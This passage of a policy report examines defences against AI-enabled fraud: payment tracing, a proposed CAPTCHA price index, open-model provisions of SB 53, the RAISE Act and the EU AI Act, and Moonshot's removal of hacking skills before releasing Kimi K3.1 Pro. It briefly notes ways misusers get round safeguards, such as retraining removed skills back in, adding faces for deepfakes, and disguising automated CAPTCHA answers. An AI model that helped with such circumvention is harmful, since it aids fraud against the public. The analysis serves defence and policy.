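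Investigators can also find an operation through its payments, without knowing how it writes its messages. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues followed spam advertisements through to purchases and found that a few banks handled most of the sales. A spammer can rewrite an email in seconds and rent new internet addresses within minutes, but finding a new bank is much harder. Banks and card companies can therefore interrupt the income from millions of messages by closing a few merchants' accounts.

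Fraudsters who take cryptocurrency don't need those banks, although companies such as Chainalysis can often trace their payments. Investigators also can't tell from payment records whether anyone used AI, since a pharmacy's sales look the same whoever wrote its advertisements. The main drawbacks of monitoring payments are that banks examine many innocent transactions and sometimes close the accounts of legitimate businesses by mistake.

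### A price index for CAPTCHA answers

Researchers could also look for signs of automation in prices, which would not require reading private messages. To build a price index, they might buy 100 answers a week to each of ten kinds of CAPTCHA from each of seven solving services. They could check every answer if the puzzles were on their own test sites. The 364,000 answers a year would cost about $730 at $2 per thousand, though staff time would cost far more.

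They would then compare the price with the cost of human labour. If a worker earns w dollars an hour and takes t seconds per answer, 1,000 answers cost

L = 1,000 × w × t / 3,600

Suppose workers earn 25 cents an hour and take ten seconds per answer, so labor for a thousand answers costs 69 cents. If the price of a thousand answers to a hard picture puzzle fell from $2 to 40 cents, the workers would have to accept 14 cents an hour or answer in less than six seconds, even if the service kept nothing for itself. Such a drop suggests that the service has automated the work, but there are at least three other explanations.

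| Explanation | What else the researchers would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Automation | Answers arrive faster and at a steadier pace, including at busy hours; accuracy may collapse when the puzzle changes |
| Subsidy | One service cuts its price to win customers, with no change in speed, and later raises it |
| Fraud | Many answers are wrong or never arrive, and the service may disappear with customers' deposits |
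| Cheaper labour | Answers still slow down at busy hours; advertised pay falls, or the busy hours shift to another time zone |

Each sign has weaknesses. A service can delay its software's answers to make them look human, or send only the difficult puzzles to workers. A gang that uses forced labor may pay less than the market wage, so L would be too high. The puzzle may also have become easier, which would make human answers cheaper. The evidence of automation would be much stronger if several unrelated services cut their prices below L in the same month and began answering within a few seconds.

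The index could miss automation entirely, because software sellers have often charged about as much as services that employ people. A fall in price also wouldn't show whether the software used an open-weight model. Researchers could compare the date of the fall with the release dates of new models and published solvers, but that would only suggest a connection.

### What the law requires

Recent AI laws place most of their duties on the companies that train models. California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 calculations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing on the model. A home computer that performs 100 trillion calculations a second would complete 9 × 10^16 in 15 minutes of fine-tuning, about a billionth of the threshold. Someone who adapts a downloaded model at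 home therefore almost certainly has no duties under SB 53.

The original developer has some legal duties. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, so the developer must first publish a report on the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. After release, a developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its model within 15 days of discovering it, but without logs it may never discover the incident. The law also does not say whether a copy altered by someone else is still the developer's model.

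Most spam and fraud would fall outside the reporting duty. To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Theft by deception can qualify, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The FBI estimates that losses from the Outsider phishing kit exceed $1 billion, but that total covers millions of stolen cards, and people ran the scams.

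New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, uses almost the same definitions. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment now defines these developers by revenue instead of computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the act exempts universities and applies only to models with some connection to New York. Neither state's law imposes any duties on a fraudster using a small adapted model.

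Under the EU AI Act, people who modify a model become providers, with legal duties of their own, only if they use more than one-third of the computing that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model that took 3 × 10^24 calculations to train, the threshold would be 10^24, about 11 million times the computing used in the 15 minutes of home fine-tuning.

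A much lower threshold would cover thousands of harmless hobby projects, and fraudsters would be the least likely to register. Laws against fraud already apply to them however much computing they use. Placing duties on the sites that distribute models may be more practical. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms that moderate users' content to have a procedure for receiving complaints and removing material.

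### Removing skills before release

Developers have the most control over a model before they publish it. Moonshot used that control before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Maier explains that during training, the company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, when the model learned by trial and error. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

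To measure the removal's effect, Moonshot also trained a version without it. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open models.

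| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model still solved nine-tenths as many tasks as before. The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker could also switch to DeepSeek's model, which scored higher, or try to train the missing material back into Moonshot's. Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep a free model from extending what attackers could already do with the best closed models.

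The method would probably do even less against fraud. A developer could delete scam emails and phishing pages from the training data, but AkiraBot's operator needed only polite advertisements, and the Chinese dating studio needed only friendly conversation. A model that couldn't write either would be of little use to anyone. These messages become fraudulent because the sender lies about who he is or what he is selling, which the model usually can't check.

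Removing training data is slightly more promising for images. A developer could leave out sexual pictures and recognisable people, so that the published model was bad at making sexual deepfakes. But if 20 photographs are enough to teach a model a new face, an abuser can supply what the developer left out. Removing data should work best for skills that depend on specialised material that most users don't need and attackers can't easily find.

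Some developers delay publication instead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks. A delay gives programmers time to fix flaws before attackers can download the model. A delay is less useful against fraud, because a few extra months will not make most people harder to deceive.

### The case for open release

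Many people use open models for work that a hosted service could not do or that its provider would have no commercial reason to support. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants in places with no signal. Mozilla makes and advocates for open software, but these benefits don't depend on its broader argument.

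Defenders also use open models. Moonshot argues that they help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. A bank or hospital can run one on its own machines without sending confidential code to another company. Any system that gave the developer logs from every copy would expose spammers' prompts, but it would also take this privacy away from legitimate users.

Open models let researchers examine the parameters and keep a copy that never changes, whereas a hosted model may disappear before anyone can repeat an experiment. Salman and Bicakci could retrain the CAPTCHA detector they used and design alterations to defeat it only because another team had published it.

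Critics reply that a release is permanent. Britain's AI Security Institute, as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, warns that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". How much a new release adds to that risk depends on the crime. An attacker looking for software flaws might gain a great deal from a better model, but spammers would gain little, because the models they can already download write acceptable advertisements and can't be recalled.

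Open models now trail closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Several other leading open models were two to six months behind when their weights were released. The gap seems to be wider on hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and found a gap of six to seven months. The AI Security Institute has estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

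Because of this gap, AI companies' misuse reports can give some warning about open models. If criminals start using the best hosted model for something new, others may be able to do the same privately with an open model three to seven months later. Banks, software makers and police would have that long to prepare, or less if the company was slow to detect or publish the case.

The leading open models are far too large to run on home computers, so criminals who rely on such machines will usually have to wait longer for those models' abilities. The most common models on the exposed servers that SentinelLABS found had only 8 to 14 billion parameters. Until small models catch up, most criminals who want the abilities of the largest open models will have to use a hosting service or rent machines, and the companies providing these can cut them off once someone traces the abuse.
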